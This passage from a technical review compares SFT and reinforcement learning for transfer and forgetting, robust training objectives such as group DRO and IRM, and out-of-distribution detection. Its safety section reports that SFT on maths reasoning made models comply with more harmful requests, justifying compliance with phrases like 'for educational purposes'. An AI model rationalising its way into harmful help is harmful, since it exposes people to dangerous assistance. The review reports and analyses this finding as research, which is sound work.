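Jin and colleagues also looked for the damage in the weights by splitting each weight matrix into a set of directions and its strength along each one. Fine-tuning rotated the directions but hardly changed the strengths. Resetting the directions in the first quarter of the layers recovered 70 to 80% of accuracy under the new rule. But RL and SFT rotated the directions by very similar amounts, so the size of the rotation can't explain why RL helped and SFT did harm.

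### Does the model keep its old abilities?

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, compared over 20 public reasoning models and found that those tuned with RL transferred more of their gains in mathematics to other tasks than those tuned with SFT. Because public models differ in many ways, the researchers also ran a controlled experiment. They tuned Qwen3-14B-Base on one set of maths problems, either by SFT on solutions from the larger Qwen3-32B or by GRPO with a reward for correct final answers. They trained two SFT models, one on solutions with long reasoning and one on solutions without it.

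| Tests (four each) | Base | SFT, long reasoning | SFT, no long reasoning | RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 27.7 | 49.8 | 32.2 | 53.8 |
| Other reasoning | 30.2 | 45.3 | 44.1 | 51.0 |
| Other tasks | 45.7 | 21.1 | 29.0 | 53.2 |

(These averages are calculated from the individual test scores. The published average for RL on other reasoning, 60.0, appears to be a slip.)

In the table, SFT's apparent transfer to other reasoning comes almost entirely from one planning test, where the base model scored only 10.7 and the SFT models almost 70. On the other three tests, the base model averaged 36.6, the SFT model with long reasoning 37.5 and the RL model 46.2. The same planning test distorts the "transferability index" that Huan and colleagues propose, which divides the relative gain on other tasks by the relative gain in mathematics. For other reasoning, the index is 741.5 for the SFT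 model without long reasoning and 79.6 for the RL model, although the RL model scored higher on three of the four tests.

The bottom row mostly measures retention. On instruction following, SFT with long reasoning lowered the score from 69.2 to 42.3, while RL left it at 70.0. On HaluEval, a set of yes-or-no questions about whether a text contains made-up claims, SFT lowered the score from 35.7 to 2.3. Guessing would score about 50, so 2.3 probably means the model rarely answered in a form the scoring program could read.

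#### Distance from the base model

*RL's Razor*, by Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, links forgetting to KL divergence from the base model and offers an explanation for the difference. RL tends to stay closer to the base model because it trains on the model's own answers. If divergence determines forgetting, SFT that stayed as close to the base model should forget no more than RL does.

Huan and colleagues also measured lower KL divergence for their RL model than for their SFT models. A second measure, the shift in the models' internal activations, matches the scores less closely. On the tasks in the bottom row, the shift was almost the same for RL (36.9) and SFT with long reasoning (38.2), although their scores were 32 points apart. SFT without long reasoning had a much larger shift (113.7) but scored better than SFT with long reasoning.

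Keeping a fine-tuned model close to its base model also isn't enough to make a new skill transfer. When Lin and colleagues did this with SFT, performance under new instructions improved, but less than it did with varied prompts. Performance on the original task and on harder puzzles sometimes fell slightly.

#### A look at internal features

In *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) repeated the controlled experiment with Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen2.5-7B on the same 47,000 maths problems. On five multiple-choice tests of science, medicine and common sense, the smaller model averaged 38.0 before tuning, 32.6 after SFT and 47.8 after RL. The larger model averaged 53.7, 40.8 and 55.6.

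They then compared the models' internal activations using a sparse crosscoder, a small network that describes the activations of several models with one shared list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. For each feature, they calculated

‖tuned‖ / (‖base‖ + ‖tuned‖),

where each term is the size of the feature's contribution to that model's activations. A value of 0.5 means that the models share the feature equally, and a value near 1 means that only the tuned model uses it. Most features were near 0.5 after either method. SFT produced many features above 0.8, most of them early in training, and RL produced few.

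This difference may be due to the learning rate, which was 50 times higher for SFT than for RL. A higher rate could by itself change the model more and cause more forgetting. Developers normally use much lower rates for RL, so the comparison is realistic, but it can't establish that the training objective caused the difference.

Shi and colleagues also looked for the features behind RL's gains. Using questions that the RL model got right and the base model got wrong, they found 50 features in the smaller model and 16 in the larger one that RL had strengthened on all five tests. Switching these features off made the RL models fail on 14 to 46% of those questions, and turning them up in the base models corrected 12.5 to 56% of their wrong answers.

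The selection guarantees the direction of these apparently large effects, because the RL model starts with every answer right and the base model with every answer wrong. Scrambling the base model's answers to four-option questions by any means would correct roughly a quarter of them. Shi and colleagues report no comparison with randomly chosen features, which would show how much of the effect is specific to the features they tested.

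### What happens if SFT goes on for longer?

The feature study used only one pass through the data for SFT. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* that one pass is too few when the training answers contain long reasoning. They fine-tuned Qwen3-14B-Base on about 20,000 maths problems with long solutions written by Qwen3-32B, and tested it throughout eight passes. The table shows averages over three runs.

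| Passes through the data | Science, GPQA-Diamond (%) | Programming, LiveCodeBench (%) | Following instructions, IFEval (%) | Length of science answers (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 41.8 | 37.5 | 64.2 | 1,000 |
| ¼ | 29.3 | 15.5 | 35.6 | 23,300 |
| 1 | 46.1 | 42.0 | 58.2 | 17,000 |
| 2 | 51.7 | 48.2 | 61.7 | 14,100 |
| 4 | 60.0 | 53.3 | 65.9 | 10,000 |
| 8 | 63.4 | 54.5 | 68.4 | 9,000 |

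Scores on all three tests fell at first and then rose above the base model's. For the main run, Ren and colleagues report a rise from 44.1% to 63.3% on GPQA-Diamond, but their appendix gives the base score as 41.8%. A researcher who tested the model after one pass through the data would have concluded that SFT on mathematics harms instruction following, but after eight passes the model followed instructions slightly better than it had before training. It had therefore learned a transferable skill while keeping an old one.

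The last column suggests that scores dip because, early in training, the model imitates the length of the teacher's reasoning before it learns to use that length. Its answers at this stage include unproductive attempts, and since answers were limited to about 32,800 tokens, many probably ended without a conclusion. Later in training, the model writes shorter answers and checks its results more effectively.

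Training length does not explain everything that Huan and colleagues found. Ren and colleagues' model, trained for a single pass at a low learning rate, scored 40.5 on instruction following, close to the 42.3 that Huan and colleagues reported. But it scored 59.8 on HaluEval, where Huan and colleagues' SFT model had scored 2.3. That low score more likely comes from a difference in prompts or scoring than from training length.

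#### Better data and stronger models

Ren and colleagues then kept the training schedule fixed and changed the data. The scores are for Qwen3-14B after eight passes.

| Training data | Science (%) | Programming (%) | Following instructions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 44.1 | 37.5 | 64.2 |
| Maths with long reasoning | 63.3 | 55.1 | 68.9 |
| Same answers without the long reasoning | 48.3 | 40.3 | 71.7 |
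| Same problems, human solutions of mixed quality | 38.4 | 20.4 | 52.8 |
| Number puzzles with long reasoning | 53.0 | 43.8 | 61.3 |

The human solutions often skipped steps, and training on them lowered all three scores. The puzzles only involve combining a set of numbers to reach a target, so they contain almost no knowledge useful for science or programming. The gains probably come from habits such as checking a result and trying another approach. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026), which covers models that process images and text, likewise proposes filtering the SFT data to close the gap with RL.

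The base model mattered too. With the same maths data, Qwen3-8B gained 9 points on science and 2 on programming. Qwen3-1.7B fell from 14.3% to 9.4% on science, and its answers there still averaged 28,200 tokens at the end of training. But it improved on some tests, including a broad knowledge test, where it rose from 22.0% to 33.7%.

#### A contrary result from biology

More passes do not always help. *How Post-Training Shapes Biological Reasoning Models* (Fesser, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) covers more than 100 models trained on questions about DNA, RNA and proteins. Its OOD tests used molecular networks, a disease and species absent from the training data, so they are closer to natural shifts than a card game with new rules.

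For a 1.7-billion-parameter model on DNA, in-distribution accuracy rose from about 68% after one pass to 90% after 16. Out-of-distribution accuracy peaked at about 73% after two to four passes and fell back to 68% after 32. Reinforcement learning from a strong supervised fine-tuning checkpoint then raised out-of-distribution accuracy by about 5 points.

The two studies also differ on repetition. With the number of training steps fixed, Ren and colleagues' model scored 59.9% on science after eight passes over 2,500 examples but only 46.8% after one pass over 20,000. In Fesser and colleagues' biology study, adding new examples was safer than repeating old ones. Model size may be part of the reason. Fesser and colleagues mainly used models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, and small models gained least from long training in Ren and colleagues' study. The kind of shift may matter as well. A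 habit of checking one's work is useful in any subject, but a new species or disease may involve different mechanisms, which a model can't learn by practising on the old ones.

#### SFT against RL on the same questions

Ren and colleagues also ran GRPO on the same base model and maths problems, with the same number of updates. SFT scored higher than GRPO on all five reasoning tests, including 63.3% against 51.2% on science and 66.0% against 19.7% on AIME24, a set of 30 competition maths problems. Results on instruction following and truthfulness were mixed.

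The RL run by Ren and colleagues was probably weak. Huan and colleagues reached 55.7% on AIME24 with GRPO on the same base model, which is 36 points higher. In their study, RL and SFT with long reasoning differed by only 4 points. Public tests like AIME24 may also be contaminated, although that affects both methods. Ren and colleagues don't claim that SFT is better in general, and they point out that they did not match the total computation.

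### The effect on safety

SFT with long reasoning, which helped with science, also made the model comply with more harmful requests. Ren and colleagues gave their models 300 such requests and had GPT-4.1 judge the replies. The base model fully complied with 20.0% of the requests, compared with 53.7% after SFT with long reasoning. After SFT on the same problems and answers without the long reasoning, the model fully complied with 23.3%, but this small increase over the base model could be chance.

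None of the training problems were about anything harmful. In the examples Ren and colleagues examined, the base model often refused briefly, while the tuned model noted the risk, gave a justification such as "for educational purposes" and then complied. A search for phrases typical of this pattern found them in 6.3% of the base model's replies, 31.0% after SFT without long reasoning and 67.3% after SFT with long reasoning. Ren and colleagues suspect that the model has learned to persist when it meets obstacles and treats its own reluctance as another obstacle.

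The phrase search is crude, and the correlation doesn't prove that the justifications cause the compliance. The experiment also started from base models without safety training, so it doesn't show how much safety a finished assistant would lose. The comparison of SFT with GRPO didn't test safety, so it is unclear whether RL on the same problems would have avoided the damage. A developer who tunes a model on reasoning in one domain should test its refusals again afterwards, because they can get worse even as scores in other subjects rise.

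### Which variables have been isolated?

Studies have isolated the effect of training data better than that of any other variable. Ren and colleagues changed only the solutions, keeping the problems and training schedule the same, and Lin and colleagues changed only the wording of the instructions. Both changes had large effects on transfer.

Researchers can also isolate the effect of training length well, because they can test one run at many points. Longer training can raise or lower OOD accuracy depending on the task, so the number of passes needs checking each time. Source accuracy is a poor guide, since it kept rising in the biology study while OOD accuracy fell, so it is safer to check on a separate development domain.

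The evidence on the base model is weaker. The four Qwen3 models that Ren and colleagues compared differ in prior knowledge as well as size, and differences in pretraining data confound comparisons between model families.

Of the four factors, the algorithm is the least well isolated. In the experiments by Huan, Shi and Ren and their colleagues, SFT and RL used the same problems, but the SFT models learned from a stronger teacher's answers, while the RL models learned from their own attempts, including the wrong ones. Learning rates and total computation could also differ. A cleaner comparison would run SFT on the model's own correct answers, resampled throughout training, with the learning rate tuned separately for each method. With a right-or-wrong reward, GRPO differs from this mainly in that it also learns from wrong answers and weights questions by difficulty. If the two models then transferred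 equally well, the advantage of RL would come from training on the model's own answers rather than a teacher's.

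## Do training objectives designed for robustness work?

Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning both optimise an average. If a group makes up 1% of the training examples, a model can get most of that group wrong and its average loss will hardly rise. Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) optimises the worst case instead. It can raise accuracy by more than ten points on groups the developer identified in advance, but there is much less evidence that it helps on domains nobody anticipated.

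### Which domains does the objective protect?

Formally, DRO minimises the largest expected loss over a set of distributions 𝒬:

min over θ of [max over Q in 𝒬 of E_Q ℓ(θ; x, y)].

Here θ is the model's weights and ℓ is the loss on an example. If the target domain is in 𝒬, the model's expected loss there can't exceed the maximum, but the objective gives no guarantee for domains outside 𝒬.

Suppose a training set contains 900 majority examples with an average loss of 0.1 and 100 minority examples with an average loss of 1.5. The model's worst-case loss then depends heavily on 𝒬.

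| Distributions in 𝒬 | Largest expected loss |
|---|---|
| The training distribution only | 0.24 |
| Mixtures with at most 30% minority examples | 0.52 |
| All mixtures of the two groups | 1.50 |
| All mixtures of two random halves of the data | about 0.24 |
| Every possible selection of 5% of the examples | at least 1.50 |

The first row is ordinary training. In the third, the maximum is the loss of the worst group, because a weighted average of two losses can't exceed the larger one. Using random halves as the groups doesn't protect the minority, since each half contains the same share of it. The objective in the last row needs no group labels, but the hardest 5% of examples may be mostly typing errors and wrong labels.

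### One step of group DRO

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, use all mixtures of groups that the developer defines. Their algorithm, group DRO, gives each group g a weight q_g and alternates between two updates. Written for all groups at once, with L_g as the average loss of group g, these are

q_g ← q_g exp(η L_g) / Σ_h q_h exp(η L_h),

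θ ← θ − κ Σ_g q_g ∇L_g,

where η and κ are step sizes. The first update moves weight towards groups with high loss, and the second trains the model on the reweighted loss.

In the example above, let both groups start with a weight of 0.5 and let η be 1. The majority's weight is multiplied by exp(0.1) = 1.105 and the minority's by exp(1.5) = 4.482. Rescaled to sum to 1, the weights are about 0.20 and 0.80. The minority now has 80% of the influence on the model's next update, compared with 10% in ordinary training. If the losses stayed the same, its weight would rise to 0.94 after another step. Once the minority's loss falls below the majority's, the weights start to move back.

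The algorithm needs a group label for every training example, but not when the model is in use. Sagawa and colleagues divided the examples in MultiNLI (MNLI) into six groups, based on which of the three labels an example has and whether its second sentence contains "nobody", "no", "never" or "nothing". The smallest group, in which the second sentence contains one of these words but follows from the first, has 1,521 of the 206,175 training examples.

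### Why large networks also need regularisation

A large network can fit almost every training example, including those in the smallest group. The average training loss and the worst group's training loss are then both close to zero, so group DRO has nothing left to correct. The model can still fail on new examples from a small group because it has memorised the few it was trained on. Regularisation stops a model from fitting its training data too closely. Sagawa and colleagues regularised BERT on MNLI by stopping training after three passes through the data instead of 20.

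| Training | Worst group, training data (%) | Worst group, test data (%) | Average, test data (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 20 passes | 99.9 | 65.7 | 82.5 |
| Group DRO, 20 passes | 99.0 | 66.4 | 82.0 |
| Ordinary, 3 passes | 78.6 | 66.0 | 82.8 |
| Group DRO, 3 passes | 83.3 | 77.7 | 81.4 |

Neither change helped much by itself, but together they raised worst-group accuracy by about 12 points and lowered average accuracy by about one point. A stronger penalty on large weights, which worked well for image models, did not help BERT.

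The result seems to conflict with the experiments of Tu and colleagues, in which accuracy on the challenge set HANS kept rising until about the tenth pass. Both results can be right, because Tu and colleagues used ordinary training and tested a different shortcut. But developers can't assume that the best number of passes for one objective is also best for another.

Could a developer skip the algorithm and just sample every group equally often? On MNLI, this gave a worst-group accuracy of 64.8%, compared with 66.4% for ordinary training and 77.7% for group DRO. Some groups are harder to fit than others of the same size, and fixed weights can't take account of that. Sagawa and colleagues also construct a case with two examples in which the best model has a worst-case loss of 0.6, but any fixed weighting leads to a model with a worst-case loss of 1.0. (This can't happen if the loss is convex,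 meaning bowl-shaped, but the loss of a neural network isn't.)

They also tried adding C/√n_g to each group's loss, where n_g is the number of examples in the group. With C = 1, this adds 0.10 for a group of 100 and 0.03 for a group of 900. The larger addition compensates for the smaller group's greater tendency to overfit. The adjustment raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5% on Waterbirds, a set of composite photographs in which land birds mostly appear in front of land and water birds in front of water. They did not test the adjustment separately on text.

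### Training without group labels

Labelling groups is expensive. For CivilComments, annotators have to mark every identity that a comment mentions. Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, propose a method that needs such labels only for a small validation set:

1. Train a model in the ordinary way, but stop early.
2. Collect the training examples that it gets wrong.
3. Train a new model on all the data, repeating the collected examples a fixed number of times.

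The idea is that the first model learns the shortcut, so its mistakes will include many examples where the shortcut fails. Liu and colleagues compared this method with group DRO and CVaR DRO, which minimises the average loss on the hardest examples, whatever their group.

| Method | MNLI, worst group (%) | MNLI, average (%) | CivilComments, worst group (%) | CivilComments, average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
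| Ordinary training | 67.9 | 82.4 | 57.4 | 92.6 |
| CVaR DRO | 68.0 | 82.0 | 60.5 | 92.5 |
| Just Train Twice | 72.6 | 78.6 | 69.3 | 91.1 |
| Group DRO | 77.7 | 81.4 | 69.9 | 88.9 |

Just Train Twice achieved 95% of group DRO's gain on CivilComments but only 48% on MNLI. The method trains a second model with extra weight on the training examples the first model got wrong, and these mistakes help to explain the difference. In CivilComments, they included 97% of the worst group, which made up 7.8% of the mistakes and 0.9% of the training data. In MNLI, they included 67% of the worst group, which made up only 2.2% of the mistakes. Almost all the extra training on MNLI therefore went to other groups, and average accuracy fell by 3.8 points.

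Liu and colleagues note that on CivilComments, balancing the toxic and non-toxic labels gives about the same worst-group accuracy as group DRO, so information about identities may contribute little to the gains. Group DRO also had a higher average error rate than ordinary training, 11.1% compared with 7.4%.

Just Train Twice depends heavily on its settings. If the first model trains for too long, it fits all the examples and leaves no mistakes to collect, as *Towards Group Robustness in the presence of Partial Group Labels* (2022) also points out. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 86.7% when Liu and colleagues chose the settings by worst-group accuracy on validation data, but 62.5% when they chose them by average accuracy, which is lower than the 72.6% of ordinary training with well-chosen settings. They needed only 119 validation images with group labels to choose good settings. The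 method therefore needs far fewer group labels, but someone still has to know which groups to label.

### Retraining only the last layer

In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) found that ordinary training often produces good features, but that the output layer gives too much weight to the wrong ones. The methods above, by contrast, assume that the whole network has to be trained differently.

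An image model was trained on a version of Waterbirds in which the background always matched the bird. On test images where the background could differ, its worst-group accuracy was 38.4%. With the backgrounds replaced by plain grey, the same model reached 94%. It had learned to recognise the birds but relied on the background when there was one.

Their remedy is to train a model as usual, then replace its output layer with a new one fitted on a small set with equally many examples from each group. This is the reverse of the method that trains the output layer before the rest of the network. For MNLI, the balanced set would contain about 600 examples from each of the six groups. Worst-group accuracy on MNLI rose from 65.9% to 74.7%, and average accuracy fell by only 0.7 points. On CivilComments, worst-group accuracy rose from 55.6% to 70.1%, about the same as with group DRO, while average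 accuracy fell from 92.1% to 87.2%.

The balanced set works much better if it consists of examples the network wasn't trained on. *Improved Group Robustness via Classifier Retraining on Independent Splits* (Nguyen, 2022) applies this principle by training the features on one part of the data and the output layer on another. This method compared favourably with group DRO and Just Train Twice on image and text benchmarks.

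A new output layer can only use features that the network already has. Kirichenko and colleagues could not recover the useful features well in an artificial image task where a very simple shortcut always gave the right answer and the real task was hard. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert applied the method to medical data in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2023), and conclude that it can help the worst-performing group but that the resulting model remains susceptible to spurious correlations.

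### Worst-case topics in language modelling

In classification, the groups usually combine a label with a suspected shortcut. Language modelling data has no such labels, so Oren, Sagawa and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Language Modeling*, used topics instead. They clustered the training sentences into ten topics and minimised the loss on the worst mixture of topics that could make up a given share of the training data.

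Oren and colleagues measured perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per word. A perplexity of 32 means the model is as uncertain as if it had to choose among 32 equally likely words. A small transformer trained only on Yelp reviews had a perplexity of 32 on new reviews. When they added news sentences until reviews made up only 10% of the training data, perplexity rose to 43, although the number of reviews stayed the same. Training with their robustness objective reduced perplexity by 5.5 points.

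Oren and colleagues had to change standard DRO in two ways. They grouped sentences by topic, because without topics the objective concentrated on the hardest individual sentences, many of them garbled, and perplexity rose above 80. They also subtracted an estimate of each topic's difficulty from the loss, because with the usual loss the objective concentrated on news, which is less predictable than reviews. The estimate came from a simple model that predicts each word from the one before it.

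Suppose a model has a loss of 4.2 on news and 3.8 on reviews, and the lowest possible losses are 4.1 and 3.3. Measured by loss alone, news is the worst topic, but the model can improve by only 0.1 there. If we subtract the lowest possible loss from each, reviews are the worst topic, because the model can still improve by 0.5. The distinction between a difficult domain and a badly learned one also separates the source drop from the target drop.

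### Looking for relationships that hold everywhere

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) is more ambitious because it aims to make a model work in new environments that are not mixtures of the training environments. The developer trains the model on several environments, such as reviews from different shops, and looks for features on which the same output layer is optimal in all of them.

Suppose reviews mentioning a refund are negative 90% of the time at one shop and 70% at another. The best prediction from this feature differs between the shops, so IRM should discard the feature. If reviews containing "terrible" are negative 95% of the time at both shops, IRM can keep that feature.

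In practice, developers minimise

Σ_e [R_e + λ‖∇_w R_e‖²],

where R_e is the loss in environment e and w the weights of the output layer. At the optimal output layer for an environment, the gradient ∇_w R_e is zero, so the second term penalises an output layer that some environment would prefer to change.

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, analyse a simple model of such data. Each input combines invariant features, whose relationship with the label never changes, and d environmental features, whose relationship with the label varies. Even with unlimited data from each of E environments, they find serious problems:

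- If the input is a linear combination of the features, IRM finds the best invariant predictor when E is greater than d. Otherwise its solution relies on environmental features. With 100 environmental features, a developer would need at least 101 environments.
- With too few environments, some predictor that uses only environmental features has a lower training loss than the best invariant one.
- If the combination is non-linear, there is a predictor that looks almost perfect by the IRM objective but behaves like ordinary training in sufficiently different environments. Where the environmental relationships are reversed, its accuracy is close to zero.

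The third result proves that a bad solution exists, not that training will find it. But it removes the main reason to prefer IRM, because a good value of the objective is no longer evidence that the model will work in new environments. In *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) report that the practical version of IRM can miss obvious invariances even in very simple problems, can generalise worse to new environments than ordinary training, and is extremely sensitive to which examples are sampled.

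### Choosing the pretraining mixture

Large language models learn from a mixture of sources such as web pages, books and code. *DoReMi* (Xie, Pham and colleagues, 2023) uses group DRO to choose how much of each source to include, then trains the large model in the ordinary way.

First they train a small reference model on an initial mixture. They then train a second model of the same size with group DRO, using the difference between its loss and the reference model's loss on each domain. A domain gains weight when the second model lags behind the reference model on it, much as a topic did in the method of Oren and colleagues. They use the average weights over this training run as the mixture for the large model.

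Xie and colleagues used 280-million-parameter models to choose the mixture of training data for an 8-billion-parameter model trained on The Pile, a public collection of text from 22 sources. The two small training runs took 8% as much computation as the large one. The large model's average accuracy on five tasks, mostly question answering, was 6.5 points higher than with the default mixture, and it matched the default's final accuracy with 2.6 times fewer training steps.

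The new mixture raised the share of general web pages from Pile-CC from 11% to 61% and cut that of scientific papers from arXiv from 10.5% to 0.4%. Even so, the large model's perplexity improved on all 22 sources. Xie and colleagues suggest that very predictable and very unpredictable text needs few examples, and that the model can learn much of the rest from other sources.

#### How well does this replicate?

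The paper's results are mixed. On a second dataset with only eight domains, the method had a smaller effect. After one round, the large model was about as accurate as one trained on equal shares of each domain. After a second round, it matched a model whose data mixture had been tuned on the test tasks.

On The Pile, the size of the small model also matters. When it had 1 billion parameters instead of 280 million, the method gave most of the extra weight to OpenWebText2, a different collection of web pages. The resulting 8-billion-parameter model still beat the default on every source, but its average log-perplexity was 1.54, compared with 1.40 when the small model had 280 million parameters and 1.64 for the default.

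The robustly trained 1-billion-parameter model was worse than an ordinary model of the same size on all 22 sources. An ordinary model trained on the mixture it produced was slightly better than the default on 19 of them, so the benefit seems to come from the mixture rather than from robust training itself. Two quite different mixtures both worked, so the mixture weights are better seen as one good choice than as the correct proportions.

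Xie has published a re-implementation and its domain weights for The Pile. Domain weights depend on the tokenizer as well as the reference model, so anyone repeating the experiment has to account for both. The most useful result to check would be the improvement on arXiv papers after their share of the training data fell to about a thirtieth of what it had been. A fair set of baselines would include equal shares for all domains and a few mixtures chosen by hand, because beating one default mixture doesn't show that group DRO is a better way to choose a mixture.

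### Preference training and reinforcement learning

The same objective can also be used in later stages of training, where the groups might be languages, subjects or kinds of user, but this raises problems that don't occur with ordinary classification.

In preference training with DPO, the loss for a pair of answers is −log σ(m), where σ(m) = 1/(1 + e^(−m)). The margin m measures how much more the model favours the preferred answer over the rejected one than the starting model did. Suppose that 90% of users prefer the short answer to a question, 10% prefer the long one, and the prompt doesn't reveal which kind of user is asking. Ordinary training sets σ(m) to 0.9 for the short answer, which gives losses of 0.11 for the majority and 2.30 for the minority. Group DRO sets m to 0, which makes both losses 0.69. The worst group's loss is lower, but the model learns nothing about which answer to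 prefer.

So a robust objective can't resolve a real disagreement between groups. It can help when the groups' questions are about different things, because one model can then satisfy both. If one group's labels are so careless that they are random, its lowest possible loss is also 0.69, and group DRO will keep giving it weight although there is nothing to learn. Subtracting a reference loss, as Oren et al. and Xie et al. do, would reduce this problem.

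In reinforcement learning, the robust objective maximises the lowest average reward of any group. Suppose a model solves 60% of the problems in one subject and none in another. If the loss is 1 minus the success rate, the weights start equal and the step size is 1, the second subject will have 99.8% of the weight after ten steps, as long as the success rates don't change. But GRPO gets no training signal from a question if all the sampled answers are wrong, so training would almost stop. To avoid this, a developer could compare the model's success rate in each subject with a reference model's, or limit how much weight one subject can get.

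These calculations show where group DRO would fail if it were applied to a large assistant without changes. We can't infer from the BERT experiments how well a corrected version would work, because those experiments use tasks with fixed right answers and test on the same groups they train on.

### Known groups and unseen domains

The clearest gains, on MNLI and CivilComments, are for groups that also occur in the training data. The developer doesn't have to define these groups perfectly. In an experiment with photographs of celebrities, where hair colour was correlated with gender, Sagawa and colleagues trained a model using group DRO with labels for lipstick instead of gender, along with four irrelevant attributes. Worst-group accuracy was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% using the correct groups and 37.8% using ordinary training. But lipstick is a good stand-in for gender, and a developer who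 doesn't know what will go wrong may not choose such a good one.

The results are much weaker for domains absent from the training data. Methods including Group DRO and IRM did worse than ordinary training on the reviews and code in WILDS, and DomainBed gave a similar result for images. When Kirichenko and colleagues retrained an output layer to rely less on backgrounds, accuracy improved on images with unusual backgrounds but only slightly on drawings and other renditions, where the background isn't the main problem.

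The language-modelling experiment has the most encouraging result. Oren and colleagues trained models on news and Yelp reviews and tested them on TripAdvisor hotel reviews, where the robust objective reduced perplexity by about 4 points. The training data contained no hotel reviews, but they resemble the restaurant reviews that the objective had weighted more heavily. Ordinary training did better on common kinds of news sentence, so the robust objective might well have increased perplexity on a new domain closer to news.

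## What can be done with unlabelled text from the new domain?

Developers have to choose a training objective before they know every domain in which people will use the model. Once the model is in use, they also have the texts that users send. These texts are unlabelled, and labelling them takes time and money, but even without labels developers can use them to detect a change of domain, estimate the model's accuracy in the new domain, and adapt the model to it.

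### Noticing the shift

A classifier assigns a probability p(y|x) to each possible label y of a text x. The simplest detector treats low confidence as a sign that the text is unfamiliar. It gives each text the anomaly score

−max p(y|x)

and raises an alarm if the score is above a threshold. A text with label probabilities of 0.98 and 0.02 scores −0.98, and one with 0.55 and 0.45 scores −0.55, so the second text looks more anomalous.

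A lower threshold catches more unfamiliar texts but also raises more false alarms. In the detection half of their 2020 study, Hendrycks and colleagues compared models at the threshold that catches 95% of the OOD texts. The false alarm rate at 95% recall (FAR95) is the share of ID texts wrongly flagged at that threshold. A detector that scored texts at random would have a FAR95 of 95%.

They trained models on SST-2, the two-class version of the film review dataset SST, and then added texts from five other datasets, including newsgroup posts, image captions and sentence pairs written for inference tasks. The table also gives the AUROC, which is the probability that an OOD text gets a higher anomaly score than an ID text and would be 50% with random guessing.

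| Model | Average FAR95 (%) | Average AUROC (%) |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM with word2vec | 92.2 | 49.3 |
| Convolutional network with GloVe | 63.1 | 72.5 |
| DistilBERT | 42.5 | 83.1 |
| BERT Base | 33.0 | 88.1 |
| BERT Large | 30.5 | 88.4 |
| RoBERTa | 43.0 | 88.7 |

The pretrained transformers did far better than the older models. Three of the older models had a FAR95 of 100% on the newsgroup posts, because they were usually more confident about posts on motorcycles or computer hardware than about film reviews. RoBERTa has the highest AUROC in the table but a worse FAR95 than either BERT model. FAR95 depends on the few OOD texts that are hardest to detect, and RoBERTa was very confident about some of the image captions.

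A FAR95 of 30.5% is still too high for screening individual texts. Suppose 100 of 10,000 incoming texts come from a new domain. The detector catches 95 of them but also raises about 3,020 false alarms, so only 3% of its alarms are correct. Detecting that a whole batch has changed domain is much easier. Of 100 texts, the detector would flag about 31 if they all came from the old domain and about 95 if they all came from the new one.

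#### Measuring distance instead of confidence

Uppaal, Hu and Li (2023), in *Is Fine-tuning Needed?*, used RoBERTa-base without any fine-tuning. The model turns each text into a vector h(x), and the detector measures how far this vector lies from those of the ID texts. (ID here is relative to the task dataset, not the pretraining text.) One version uses the distance to the k-th nearest ID text. Another uses the Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class,

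min over c of (h(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h(x) − μ_c),

where μ_c is the average vector of class c and Σ is the covariance matrix of the ID vectors. Because of Σ, a deviation counts for more in directions where the ID texts vary little.

Their error measure is the reverse of FAR95. They set the threshold so that the detector accepts 95% of the ID texts, and then measure the share of OOD texts it misses. Their figures therefore can't be compared with those of Hendrycks and colleagues, although random guessing would again give an error of 95%. The table shows results with the Mahalanobis distance.

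| ID texts | OOD texts | Missed, pretrained model (%) | Missed, fine-tuned model (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newsgroup posts | SST-2 | 0.0 | 8.7 |
| Newsgroup posts | RTE (inference) | 0.0 | 28.5 |
| Newsgroup posts | IMDb | 1.2 | 20.6 |
| IMDb | SST-2 | 0.4 | 61.8 |
| News, some categories | News, other categories | 93.9 | 46.7 |

The pretrained model detected other domains almost perfectly, but it performed close to chance when the ID and OOD texts came from the same news dataset and differed only in category. Uppaal and colleagues explain both results by how the vectors cluster. The pretrained model puts each domain in its own cluster, regardless of class. Fine-tuning splits the ID cluster into one cluster per class, and texts from other domains fall between these clusters, where they are harder to distinguish from ID texts. When the OOD texts are new categories of news, their pretrained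 vectors overlap with those of the ID texts, and fine-tuning helps because it trains the model to separate categories.

(Two of the three fine-tuning methods have identical results on the news test in all eight columns, so one row is probably a copying error. The third method missed slightly more texts but still far fewer than the pretrained model.)

The near-perfect results partly reflect how different the datasets are. IMDb reviews are on average about twelve times as long as SST sentences, so a program could tell most of them apart by counting words.

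Detection got worse as fine-tuning went on, so a classifier that also has to detect new domains faces a trade-off between accuracy and detection. With newsgroup posts as the ID texts and RTE as the OOD texts, one fine-tuning method's AUROC fell from 95.5% after one pass through the data to 91.9% after ten. Training only the output layer leaves the vectors intact, but accuracy on the newsgroup task was only 61%, compared with 86% for full fine-tuning. A developer could avoid the trade-off by keeping the untuned model as a detector alongside the fine-tuned classifier, but would then have to run two models.

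#### Why an alarm doesn't predict failure

The move from IMDb to SST-2 is one of the shifts that the pretrained model detected almost perfectly. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, RoBERTa fine-tuned on IMDb scored 94.3% on IMDb and 91.0% on SST-2. A system that refused to answer whenever the detector raised an alarm would turn away more than 99% of the SST-2 sentences, although it would have classified about 91% of them correctly. (The two studies used different sizes of RoBERTa, so these figures only roughly describe a single system.)

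A detector uses only the input x, so it can also miss the classifier's failures under concept shift, when only P(Y|X) changes.

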